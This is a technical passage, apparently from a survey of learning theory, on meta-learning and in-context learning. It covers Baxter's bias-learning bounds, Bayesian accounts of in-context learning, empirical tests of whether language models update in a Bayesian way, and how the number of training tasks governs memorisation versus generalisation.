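Schurz's defence works, but it makes meta-induction less useful as a reply to the meta-level theorem. If each round is a whole task and each method is a learning procedure, then after 50 tasks the meta-inductive learner is guaranteed to have done nearly as well as the best procedure in its pool. If every procedure in the pool fails on task 51, the meta-inductive learner fails too, though its regret stays low. The inductive bias is now in the choice of pool. Wolpert adds that scientists compare only a few theories at a time and seldom switch after a single observation, so the guarantee offers little support for their practice.

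### One distribution for past and future tasks

Expecting success on the next task, rather than only low regret, requires an assumption that links that task to the earlier ones. The weakest such assumption in common use is that all the tasks are drawn independently from a single distribution, which need not be known in advance. Wolpert describes a similar assumption as central to the scientific method, namely that the theory that best predicts experiments not used to construct it will also best predict later ones.

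In 2005 Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost argued that meta-learning needs only the weak assumption that the process supplying learning problems makes some functions more likely than others. By Goldblum and colleagues' summary, meta-learning then escapes Wolpert's conclusion as long as datasets share structure, so that a method for selecting models also works on new datasets. Wolpert's reply that unequal weights could favour any algorithm is still correct, but it matters less if the distribution of problems stays fixed, because past tasks are then evidence about which functions are more likely.

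Both parts of the assumption are necessary. In *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem*, Liu and Guyon (2021) consider a system that recommends algorithms and has seen enough tasks to know the task distribution perfectly. They still ask under what conditions the system can benefit. If the distribution were uniform over all functions, knowing it perfectly would not help the system choose an algorithm.

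In the example with two inputs and two labels, suppose the three tasks are independent draws from one unknown distribution over the four functions, and every such distribution is equally probable beforehand. After 01 has come up twice, the probability that it comes up again is 1/2, compared with 1/4 from counting alone. On the 19-hour clock, the same assumption barely helps. After 50 different straight lines, the probability that the 51st function is a straight line is still below 1 in 10²¹, because seeing a function raises its own probability but not that of the other lines. When tasks rarely repeat, the learner must also group some functions together, so that seeing one raises the probability of the others.

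### How many tasks, and how many examples of each

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, first published in 2000, formalises these two requirements in a theorem. A task in his model is a probability distribution over input-label pairs. An *environment* is the set of all possible tasks together with a distribution Q over how likely the learner is to meet each one. For a face-recognition system, Q would put nearly all its weight on tasks of the form "tell this person from everyone else".

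Instead of one hypothesis class, the learner starts with a family of classes, and its job is to pick a class that suits the environment. Its data arrive in two stages. It gets n tasks drawn independently from Q, and then m examples drawn independently from each task. For each class H there are two quantities to compare:

- True loss of H: for each task, take the lowest error that any function in H achieves, and average this over all tasks according to Q.
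- Estimated loss of H: for each of the n training tasks, take the lowest training error that any function in H achieves, and average the n results.

Baxter proves that if n and m are large enough, then with high probability the true loss of every class in the family is at most its estimated loss plus a small margin ε. The number of tasks required grows with the logarithm of the number of noticeably different classes in the family. The theorem holds for any Q, provided that new tasks come from the same Q. Baxter credits the performance guarantees to the assumption that tasks have a probability distribution.

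His main application is a neural network that turns each input into k numerical features. The W weights that compute the features are common to all tasks, while each task has its own small set of output weights. With accuracy and confidence held fixed, the number of examples needed per task is of the order of

k + W/n.

With 10 features and 100,000 shared weights, this comes to about 100,010 examples for a single task, 1,010 per task for 100 tasks, and 20 per task for 10,000 tasks (up to constant factors). The number per task falls because examples from all the tasks help to learn the shared features. Once the features are learned, a new task from the same environment requires only on the order of k examples, here 10, because only its output weights still have to be learned. For a version of the network with yes/no outputs, Baxter also proves a nearly matching lower bound, so no algorithm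 can succeed with far fewer examples per task on every set of tasks.

For features that work on new tasks, the theorem requires on the order of W tasks, where W is 100,000 in this example. Baxter could not prove that so many are necessary, and he suspects that they are not. In an experiment with Peter Bartlett, features learned from only 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify some 2,600 unseen characters, even though the features had several hundred thousand parameters.

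The guarantee also applies only to the average over tasks, so it allows bad failures on a few of them. If the estimated loss plus ε is 0.05, even the best function in the chosen class could have an error of 0.5 or more on up to one task in ten.

The theorem ensures that the estimated loss will be close to the true loss, but both may be high if no class in the family suits the environment. Baxter calls the choice of family the learner's *hyper-bias*. If the family contains only one ideal class, there is no bias left to learn, and if it contains only the class of all functions, learning a bias is impossible because the learner has no narrower class to pick. He concedes that this may look like replacing one hard choice with another, but argues that choosing a family is often much easier. An engineer who cannot name the right features for recognising faces may still be confident that a small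 set of good features exists and that a large network can express it. This seems a fair defence for faces and handwriting, where people already know a lot about what the tasks have in common.

On the 19-hour clock, a suitable family consists of all the classes formed by adding one fixed function to every straight line. Every function belongs to exactly one of these 19¹⁷ classes, so the family excludes no function. If function 1 is a straight line, it picks out the class of straight lines. If more than a tenth of tasks fell outside that class, the chance that functions 2 to 50 would all fall inside it would be less than 0.9⁴⁹, or about 0.6%. So if all of them do, the learner has good grounds to expect another straight line, which a shared distribution alone did not provide. But the evidence supports that expectation only because the learner grouped the functions before it saw the first task.

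### Choosing among 100 million models

Goldblum and colleagues' calculation about selecting one model from 100 million uses a simpler bound of the same kind. If M is the number of candidates, n the number of validation examples and δ the permitted probability of failure, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ validation error + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

With M = 100 million and δ = 0.01, the two logarithms are 18.42 and 4.61, which add up to 23.03. Dividing by 2 × 20,000 gives 0.000576, and the square root is 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. The formula gives the 3.4 points in their text if the 2 in the denominator is left out. Increasing the pool to 10 billion candidates would raise the gap only to 2.6 points.

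The bound treats the validation examples and the future examples as independent draws from one source, so it covers new examples of the same task. If a system instead chooses among 100 million learning procedures by their average error on past tasks, and will then face new tasks from the same distribution, the formula still applies, but n is the number of past tasks. With 20,000 tasks, the gap is again at most 2.4 points. With 50 tasks, it can be as large as 48 points, which makes the bound nearly useless for yes/no problems, where guessing gives 50% error. Collecting 400 validation examples from each of the 50 tasks gives 20,000 examples in total but doesn't tighten the bound, because n is still 50.

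Learning from more tasks does not protect a system against a change in the source of those tasks. If one future task in ten comes from a different source, the average error can rise by up to 10 percentage points. Some evidence suggests that such changes matter more in practice than the size of the pool. Goldblum and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who tested existing image classifiers on newly collected versions of two standard test sets, CIFAR and ImageNet. The best models kept almost the same ranking, but their accuracy fell. Recht and colleagues attributed the fall to slight differences between the old and new images rather than to years of selecting models on the same test data.

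## How training tasks become the prior of an in-context learner

If new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, the best forecast is the posterior predictive, with the mixture of training tasks as the prior, and a well-trained sequence model should produce it. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) sets out this argument for a network that learns each task in context.

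### The lowest attainable loss

Training repeats a short cycle. The trainer clears the network's memory, draws a task τ with probability P(τ), draws a sequence x from that task, and adjusts the weights to lower the log loss on x. The network receives the sequence but no label for the task behind it. The training sequences therefore follow a single distribution, the mixture

ξ(x) = Σ P(τ) P(x | τ), summed over all tasks.

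Let π(x) be the probability that some predictor gives to the whole sequence. Its expected log loss is the average of −ln π(x) over sequences drawn from ξ. A predictor that used ξ itself would have an expected loss equal to the average of −ln ξ(x). The difference between the two is

excess loss of π = Σ ξ(x) ln [ξ(x) / π(x)], summed over all sequences.

This sum is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence) from ξ to π, the average extra log loss from predicting with π when the data come from ξ. It cannot be negative. For any positive z, ln z is at most z − 1, so minus the divergence is at most Σ ξ(x) [π(x)/ξ(x) − 1]. This bound is at most 1 − 1 = 0, because the probabilities in π sum to at most 1 and those in ξ sum to 1. The divergence is zero only if π(x) = ξ(x) for every sequence that can occur.

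The best forecast for the next item is therefore ξ's own conditional probability, ξ(x₁…xₙ) / ξ(x₁…xₙ₋₁). Writing out the mixture and applying Bayes' rule gives

ξ(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) = Σ P(τ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁, τ),

which is the posterior predictive. The frequency of each task in training, P(τ), takes the place of the prior. Nobody has to write that prior down or program Bayes' rule into the network. Whoever assembles the training data chooses the prior, knowingly or not.

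The proof identifies the optimum but does not show that training reaches it. Genewein and colleagues add that reaching it requires a network that can represent the optimal predictor and training that fully converges. The excess loss weights each sequence by its probability under ξ, so the network's predictions on a sequence that never occurs in training do not affect the loss. Its response to such a sequence depends on its architecture and on how training happened to go.

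### Two familiar coins and a fair one

Suppose each training sequence consists of flips of one coin, whose probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Before the first flip, the best forecast for heads is 0.5. If the first flip is a head, the posterior probability of the 0.8 coin is 0.8, and the forecast rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After h heads and t tails, the 0.8 coin is 4ʰ⁻ᵗ times as probable as the 0.2 coin. When there are three more heads than tails, the odds are 64 to 1 and the forecast is 0.79.

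This predictor's total loss over two flips averages 1.320 *nats*, the unit of log loss with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A predictor that always answers 0.5 loses 1.386 nats, so its KL divergence is the difference, 0.066 nats.

The table compares the average loss per flip of two predictors on a fair coin. One is the ideal predictor for these two coins, and the other was trained on coins whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

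| Fair flips so far | Trained on 0.2 and 0.8 only | Trained on all probabilities equally | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 100 | 0.867 | 0.709 | 0.693 |
| 10,000 | 0.911 | 0.694 | 0.693 |
| Limit | 0.916 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The two-coin predictor never recovers on a fair coin, because its posterior can only move between two coins that each give one face a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. Either of them loses an average of −½ ln 0.8 − ½ ln 0.2 = 0.916 nats per flip when the real coin is fair. After 100 flips, one face typically leads by about eight, which makes the odds roughly 65,000 to 1 in favour of one biased coin over the other. The loss starts below its limit only because the posterior favours whichever coin better fits the early flips, and that advantage shrinks relative to the number of flips.

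After h heads and t tails, the predictor with the uniform prior predicts heads with probability (h + 1)/(h + t + 2), which is Laplace's rule. After 50 heads and 50 tails, it predicts exactly 0.5. A coin with a probability of exactly 0.5 had zero probability of being drawn in training, but coins arbitrarily close to it could be drawn, which is enough for the predictor to handle it. Genewein and colleagues therefore do not count such a coin as a substantially new task.

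Even a small prior weight on the right task limits the predictor's extra loss. If a task has weight w, the mixture gives every sequence at least w times the probability that the task gives it, so the mixture's total loss exceeds the task's by at most ln(1/w). If one training sequence in 1,000 had come from a fair coin, the ideal predictor's total loss on fair-coin flips would exceed the best possible by at most 6.9 nats, however many flips there were.

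A broad prior also has limits. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins with uniformly random probabilities, then tuned a short prefix, placed before the flips, to suit a different source. Tuned prefixes made the networks optimal for a single coin with probability 0.2, but not for an equal mixture of 0.2 and 0.8 coins, because further flips narrow a uniform prior to one peak and the mixture needs two. Changing the weights made the networks optimal for the mixture as well.

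The 0.916 figure is for the ideal predictor, and a real network trained on the two coins might do better or worse. A fair coin gives between 40 and 60 heads in 100 flips about 96% of the time, but only about four training sequences in a million fall in that range. Training therefore does almost nothing to correct the network's forecasts for such sequences.

### Prompts that differ from training text

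Ordinary text is unlike repeated flips of one coin, and few documents look like a list of solved examples. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) asked whether Bayesian inference could still identify the task in such a list. In their model, each training document has a hidden *concept*, such as the usual structure of a short biography, which gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The concept sets the transition probabilities of a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random among unobserved states, each with its own probabilities of emitting each word. The training text is drawn from a mixture of these models, so predicting the next word well requires inferring the concept from the words so far.

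Consider a prompt whose lines pair Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", and whose last line names Marie Curie. Each line follows the biography concept. Between the lines, however, the text jumps from a nationality to a new name, which biographies seldom do. Each example thus supplies evidence for the right concept, while the break before it can supply misleading evidence. The main theorem requires that, for every wrong concept,

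The KL divergence from the right concept to the wrong one, summed over the words of one example, is larger than the error from the break and the unusual start.

If an example supplies three nats of evidence and the error is at most two, the posterior weight of the wrong concept relative to the right one falls on average by a factor of at least e per example, or about 22,000 over ten examples. As the number of examples grows without limit, the model's most probable answer becomes the most probable answer under the right concept, which gives the lowest attainable error rate. Longer examples help because they supply more evidence while each still has only one break. When some concepts are too similar to satisfy the inequality, Xie and colleagues prove under further conditions that the excess error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples.

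The theorem also assumes that the model fits the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is one of those in training. Line breaks must be roughly as typical of one concept as of another. Under the prompt's concept, every hidden state must be reachable from every other, so that no prompt has zero probability. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical study of Hume and causal learning, rightly cautions that the theorem does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

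Xie and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 documents of synthetic text with five concepts, about 10 million tokens in total. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in both Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and LSTMs, an older recurrent design. Transformers trained on a single concept or on text with random transitions did not learn in context. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training, as the two-coin example suggests.

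With a vocabulary of 50, the largest Transformer and an LSTM had similar losses on held-out text (1.33 and 1.35), but the LSTM answered 96% of prompts correctly and the Transformer 85%. The theory does not explain this difference. Networks with similarly low average loss on text like the training data can differ in how well they handle prompts, because text in the prompt format is rare in training.

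### Pretraining error and task uncertainty

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, drop the assumption of a perfect fit and bound the error that remains after finite pretraining. Their tasks are regressions. To generate a prompt, one first draws a task type, such as linear regression, from a finite list with fixed probabilities, and then a function of that type. The prompt contains up to p inputs with noisy outputs, followed by a new input. The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the function's true value, and the forecast that minimises it is the posterior mean. For any predictor,

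risk = average (prediction − posterior mean)² + average posterior variance.

The cross term vanishes because the true value, given the prompt, equals the posterior mean on average. Wakayama and Suzuki call the first part the *Bayes gap*, which plays the same role for squared loss as KL divergence does for log loss. The second part is the uncertainty that even a perfect Bayesian predictor would have about the task, and only more examples in the prompt can reduce it.

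The coins illustrate the split when the network has to estimate a coin's probability of heads. After one head, the posterior mean is 0.68 and the posterior variance is 0.0576. A network that answers 0.6 has a Bayes gap of 0.08² = 0.0064, so its expected squared error is 0.0576 + 0.0064 = 0.064. Better pretraining could remove only the Bayes gap, which is a tenth of that error.

The bound on the Bayes gap applies to a simplified architecture, the *uniform-attention* Transformer. A standard Transformer uses attention to compute how strongly each part of the prompt influences every other part, whereas the uniform-attention version gives every example equal influence. One network turns each example into m non-negative features that add up to 1, the model averages these features over all the examples, and a second network converts the average and the new input into a prediction. The order of the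 examples therefore cannot affect the prediction, which suits independent examples because the posterior mean does not depend on their order either.

After pretraining on N prompts, the expected Bayes gap is at most of the order of

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

if we ignore logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of input variables plus one, and α, between 0 and 1, describes how smoothly the posterior mean responds to small changes in the examples. More features allow a closer approximation, which reduces the first term, but they also take more data to learn, which raises the second. With one input variable, α = 1 and 10,000 prompts of 25 examples, the best compromise is about 500 features, and the bound is of the order of 0.002. With ten input variables and the same data, it is of the order of 0.15.

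The last term depends only on the number of prompts, each drawn from a new task. With 50 tasks it stays at 0.02 however many examples each prompt contains. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error, so it does not prove that many tasks are necessary. It also assumes that training finds the weights with the lowest training loss, which standard methods may not do.

A second theorem concerns the posterior variance. After k examples, the variance is at most the *minimax risk* of the true task type plus a term for uncertainty about the type. The minimax risk is the worst-case error of the best method designed for that type alone. The extra term is proportional to

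[(1 − a)/a] e^(−Dk/2) + (T − 1) e^(−Ck),

where a is the true type's share of training tasks, T is the number of types, and D is the least evidence, in nats per example, that favours the true type over any other. C is a second rate, which is lower when the evidence is noisier. Both parts fade exponentially. If the true type made up 1% of training tasks instead of half, the first part would start 99 times larger, but with D = 1 about nine more examples would cancel the difference. A few examples may thus be enough to settle which kind of problem the prompt contains, while learning the particular function takes longer.

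This result rests on the strong assumption that every wrong type keeps predicting worse than the true one by a fixed average amount, even after adapting to all the earlier examples. A flexible type that could imitate the true function would eventually violate this assumption, although confusing the two would then make predictions only slightly worse.

In experiments with a standard GPT-2-style Transformer and two types of regression, the Bayes gap generally shrank as the number or length of the training prompts increased. A formula that used both number and length explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while formulas that used only one explained 3% or less. With enough pretraining, the network's error followed that of the exact Bayesian predictor, and within a few examples it approached the error of a predictor that was given the task type. Wakayama and Suzuki take the formula's fit as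 support for the general form of their bound, but not for its exact exponents.

### What the results assume

Both theories start from the posterior predictive, and they need similar things to be true before it helps with a new task.

| Assumption | Xie and colleagues | Wakayama and Suzuki |
|---|---|---|
| The test task has support in the training mixture | The prompt's concept is one of the training concepts | The test task is a new draw from the training mixture |
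| The prompt resembles the training sequences | Examples follow a training concept, and the breaks between them mislead less than the examples inform | The same process generates both, though the inputs may shift |
| Pretraining covers enough tasks | The model already fits the training distribution exactly | The error bound shrinks as the number and length of prompts grow |
| The architecture can represent the predictor | Assumed | Proved for uniform attention, if the posterior mean is smooth enough |

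Wakayama and Suzuki bound the effect of one departure from the second assumption. If only the distribution of inputs changes, the Bayes gap rises by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the old and new prompt distributions. Their theorem does not extend to new types of task.

The first assumption is about the world, and no amount of pretraining on the old mixture can verify it. Researchers have tested the third experimentally by varying the number of training tasks. Together, the four assumptions replace the vague requirement that tasks be related with the specific requirement that the training mixture give reasonable weight to whatever comes next.

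### Whether language models are Bayesian

Every sequence model defines a probability distribution over sequences, and its predictions are conditional probabilities under that distribution. We therefore learn very little from calling a language model Bayesian unless we specify the prior or some structure the prior must have. Because nobody knows the mixture of tasks in web text, researchers test models on prompts for which the right structure is known.

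Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one coin. A Bayesian predictor that treats order as uninformative must satisfy the *martingale property*, meaning that, given the flips so far, its forecast for the next flip equals its forecast for any later flip, averaged over the possible outcomes in between. Laplace's rule satisfies this property. After one head, it gives the next flip a 2/3 probability of heads. For the flip after that, it gives 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, which is also 2/3. If a model violates the property, generating imaginary data shifts its forecasts on average, which Falck and colleagues call "introspective hallucination".

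Several models received 50 binary outcomes and generated many continuations. Over 25 further outcomes, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 further outcomes, departures from that range became more frequent. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a task that described symptoms and diseases in words. In a separate test with binary data, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than a Bayesian model's as the number of examples grew.

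Long continuations are a harsh test, as Falck and colleagues recognise, because small failures accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. A defender could also argue that a prior learned from web text should give some weight to sequences whose frequencies drift, so a Bayesian model could fail the test. Even then, the model's forecasts would be wrong, since the outcomes in the test did not drift. The models are now old, but these tests contradicted the exact claim that language models treat examples as exchangeable and update on them by Bayes' rule. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) examines the same kind of drift directly in a model's predicted probabilities, where random sampling cannot obscure it.

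In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that the violations occur and measure how much they increase a model's loss. If the data follow a Bayesian reference predictor, the model's expected excess loss is the sum of its KL divergences from that predictor at each step, so a violation matters only to the extent that it adds to this sum. Suppose the correct forecast is 0.7, and a model answers 0.6 or 0.8 depending on the order of the examples. Its average answer is correct, but using a single order adds about 0.036 bits of loss per forecast on average.

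Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models, and report an excess of 0.020 bits per forecast for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.011 for the 14-billion version after 256 binary examples. (They first mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into the models' probabilities.) These figures are small, but they do not distinguish a model that resembles the Bayesian forecast from one that resembles a plain count of past frequencies, because the two forecasts almost coincide after 256 examples. On shorter prompts, where the forecasts differ more, the models were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to raw frequencies, which give zero probability to any symbol that has not yet appeared. They also count Laplace's rule among the non-Bayesian rivals, although it is the posterior predictive for a uniform prior. The fit was worse on linear regression, where the smaller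 model's excess was still 0.131 bits after 100 examples with one input variable and 0.318 bits with two.

The evidence so far supports describing in-context learning as "approximately Bayesian" for simple counting problems and little beyond them. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy domains to large language models by treating their output as inference over hidden concepts. However, newer tests on less familiar problems show that pretraining alone often does not produce the right updates.

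In one such test, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) asked models to infer a user's preferences from earlier choices and then recommend one of three flights (*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*). The pretrained model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about one time in three, close to chance. Further training on the assistant's recommendations raised agreement to 84%, while training on the flights that users actually preferred raised it only to 69%.

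Both results fit the derivation, though the second shows its limits. Further training on a suitable family of tasks gave the network a nearly correct prior for them. With unlimited data, training on users' actual choices should also lead to the posterior predictive, whose top choice would usually match the assistant's. The shortfall suggests that finite training stopped well short of the optimum, and that the network learns more easily from forecasts that already reflect the uncertainty than from single outcomes.

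Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models a fictional protein-classification problem, with the prior and all the relevant probabilities stated in the prompt, and asked for the posterior after each of up to six experiments. Models that had to answer at once ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true class than an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments. Newer models that could reason in writing before answering came close to the exact answer. On a harder version without an exact formula, reasoning alone failed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented simulation results. When it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

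These calculations are impressive, but they do not test the claim in the derivation. The models received their prior in the prompt and applied Bayes' rule as a known procedure, much as a statistician would. This does not show that a model's unprompted guesses follow the mixture of tasks in its training data. The failures without written reasoning also suggest that a single pass through the network does not carry out such updates reliably.

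## What happens when tasks are few, varied or unfamiliar

If the training mixture contains only a few tasks, the posterior predictive averages over only those tasks, so it predicts badly on any others. On synthetic tasks, researchers can calculate this predictor and check whether a trained network does badly in the same way.

### Counting the training tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained Transformers on linear regression. Each task is a vector w of eight numbers drawn from a bell curve. Each input x is another eight random numbers, and its label is w·x (the sum of the products of matching entries) plus noise with a variance of 0.25. A prompt holds up to 16 examples of one task, and the network predicts each label from the examples before it. The researchers varied M, the number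 of different vectors w in the training data. In the main comparison, every network was trained on 128 million prompts, so a smaller M meant more prompts per task.

Raventós and colleagues compared the networks with two formulas. Since the training mixture consists of M equally likely vectors, the posterior predictive uses a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, where pᵢ is proportional to exp[−(sum of squared errors of wᵢ on the examples so far) / 2σ²].

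Here σ² is the noise variance. No predictor has a lower expected error on the training tasks. For new tasks drawn from the whole bell curve, the best predictor is *ridge regression*, which is least squares with a pull towards zero:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X holds the inputs so far, y holds their labels, and I is the identity matrix.

In one dimension, suppose the training tasks have slopes −1 and 2, and a new task has slope 1. After the example x = 1, y = 1, slope 2 is e⁶ (about 403) times as probable as slope −1, so the training-task predictor estimates a slope of 1.99. Ridge regression estimates 0.8. After ten identical examples, the ridge estimate is 0.98, while the training-task predictor assigns slope 2 a probability of almost 1.

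With up to about 64 tasks, the networks performed like the training-task predictor, with low error on training tasks and high error on new ones. As the number of tasks increased further, they approached ridge regression much faster than the training-task predictor did. Longer training gives a network more opportunity to learn the individual tasks, and with between 1,024 and 16,384 tasks, extra sequences moved the networks away from ridge regression. The effect reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, after which extra sequences brought the networks closer to ridge regression.

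A network beyond this threshold no longer follows the exact training prior. Ridge regression spreads its prior over all vectors, although the training data contained only M of them, so it has a higher loss than the training-task predictor on training tasks but a lower loss on new ones. Even 32,768 vectors are sparse in eight dimensions. By a rough calculation, the nearest one to a typical new vector is about a third of that vector's length away. Raventós and colleagues concluded that Bayesian inference over the training tasks cannot fully explain in-context learning. They also tested a predictor that blurs each training task into a small cloud, with the amount of blur tuned for new tasks. The networks still did better, so simply failing to tell similar tasks apart does not explain their success.

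The threshold depends on the problem and the network. It rose roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, from about 16,000 tasks with 8 dimensions to about 65,000 with 32. For a smaller network, with half as many layers and narrower embeddings, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* proves that a single layer of linear attention, a much simpler architecture, needs only a small number of tasks to come close to optimally tuned ridge regression. Such a layer presumably has little room to store individual tasks. These results suggest that the large threshold in the Transformers reflects how many tasks it takes before training stops favouring memorisation, rather than how many it takes to learn what the tasks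 have in common.

### Learning to classify scrambled images

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, had already found a similar change with images. They started from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. To make a task, they multiplied the pixels of every image by one random matrix and shuffled the ten labels. A Transformer then read a series of labelled images from one task and predicted the label of the next image.

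With few training tasks, the network memorised them, and its accuracy did not improve as it read more examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it had been given, but this didn't help on new tasks. Learning new tasks from the prompt required at least 8,192 training tasks. Accuracy on unseen tasks then also rose as the network read more examples, including on tasks made from a different image collection. An ordinary classifier that saw one image at a time never generalised to new tasks, although larger classifiers could fit proportionally more training tasks.

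The table shows accuracy after 99 examples for learners trained only on scrambled digits. Guessing would give about 10%. Gradient descent here updates a network's weights after each example. VSML is an earlier in-context learner with built-in parameter sharing, so reordering the inputs or labels makes no difference.

| Test images | Transformer | Gradient descent | VSML |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 73.7% | 70.3% | 79.0% |
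| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 62.2% | 50.8% | 68.5% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4% | 37.9% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR10 (colour photographs) | 19.4% | 14.8% | 24.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.6% | 10.2% | 17.5% |

The Transformer came close to VSML without the built-in symmetry because it learned something similar from the shuffled training tasks. The designers put the inductive assumption that neither label names nor pixel positions matter into those tasks instead of the architecture. But random matrices destroy the spatial arrangement of an image, so the network could not learn from the training tasks to treat neighbouring pixels as related. This may partly explain the low accuracy on photographs, though Kirsch and colleagues also point out that 99 examples are very few for a general-purpose learner.

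### Why networks stop memorising, and start again

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the change as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. They trained Transformers on linear regression, on a classification problem, and on urns whose mix of coloured balls the network had to estimate from draws. In all three settings, the networks' behaviour fell mostly between two Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor has the training tasks as its prior, and the generalising predictor has the full distribution from which the experimenters drew those tasks. After N training steps, the model gives

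log odds of memorising over generalising = γN¹⁻ᵅΔL − ln 2 × (K_Mᵝ − K_Gᵝ).

ΔL is the amount by which memorising lowers the loss on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data each one needs. The constants α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the networks' predictions.

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the generalising predictor, which need not store individual tasks. As N grows, the loss term overtakes the complexity term and the network begins to memorise. Adding tasks makes the memorising predictor more complex, which delays the switch more than proportionally. If α were 1/2, doubling the ratio of the complexity term to γΔL would quadruple the N at which the switch occurs.

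The formula tracked the networks closely with only three fitted constants per setting. Its predicted odds, converted to probabilities, had a correlation of 0.98 or 0.99 with the networks' actual position between the two predictors in all three settings. Wider networks memorised more, which appeared in the fitted formula as a weaker penalty on complexity.

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that longer training above the threshold only brings a network closer to the generalising predictor. Their networks drifted slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. On this view, the threshold depends partly on how long the networks are trained. However, Raventós and colleagues had trained their smaller networks for four times as long, and the threshold did not move. The formula also allows generalisation to last indefinitely if there are so many tasks that the two predictors become nearly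 identical on the training data.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence of both temporary and lasting generalisation in a single experiment. They trained two-layer Transformers on K ten-state Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one, and traced the circuits that produce the predictions. A generalising network finds earlier occurrences of the current state and counts what followed them, which works for any chain. A memorising network condenses the sequence into a *task vector* that identifies one of the training chains, and retrieves that chain's stored probabilities. When the researchers copied the task vector from a sequence of chain B into a sequence of chain A, the network predicted as if the sequence came from chain B.

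| Number of training chains | Behaviour on new chains |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | The network memorises and never learns the general counting method |
| About 94 to about 7,000 | It generalises at first, then memorises if training continues |
| Above about 7,000 | It generalises, probably for as long as training lasts |

The higher threshold is an extrapolation. The time before the network starts memorising grows roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², so it would be four times as long for 5,250 chains as for 3,500. Beyond 7,000, the network appears unable to store and retrieve the chains reliably.

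The lower threshold instead comes from a race between the two circuits. Whichever circuit predicts better receives more of the weight updates, so a small early lead grows. Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general circuit without changing the architecture, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they instead sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of the chain it was reading, the threshold rose about tenfold. Near 94 chains, some networks generalised early and others never did, although they differed only in their random starting weights.

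The results of these interventions are difficult to explain by complexity and loss alone. Slowing one circuit changes which of the two predictors the network learns, without changing their complexity or eventual accuracy. Wurgaft and colleagues' fitted constants depend on how training proceeds, so they may reflect such effects, but the formula would then summarise the effects without explaining them. Its close fit is better evidence that the trade-off describes training than that it causes the outcome.

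Developers cannot tell from the training loss which predictor a network has learned, so they need to test it on held-out tasks. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss falls steadily however many tasks the network is trained on, but the loss on new tasks starts to rise when there are few training tasks. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the transition also occurs when the training tasks favour some directions over others, and that where it occurs does not depend on the distribution of test tasks.

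### Tasks from an excluded region

In Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments and Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain experiments, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead left a whole region of tasks out of training. Each of their linear-regression tasks is a vector of length 1 in ten dimensions, so the possible tasks form a sphere. They trained only on vectors within an angle φ of a chosen pole and tested on the entire sphere, with 50 examples per prompt.

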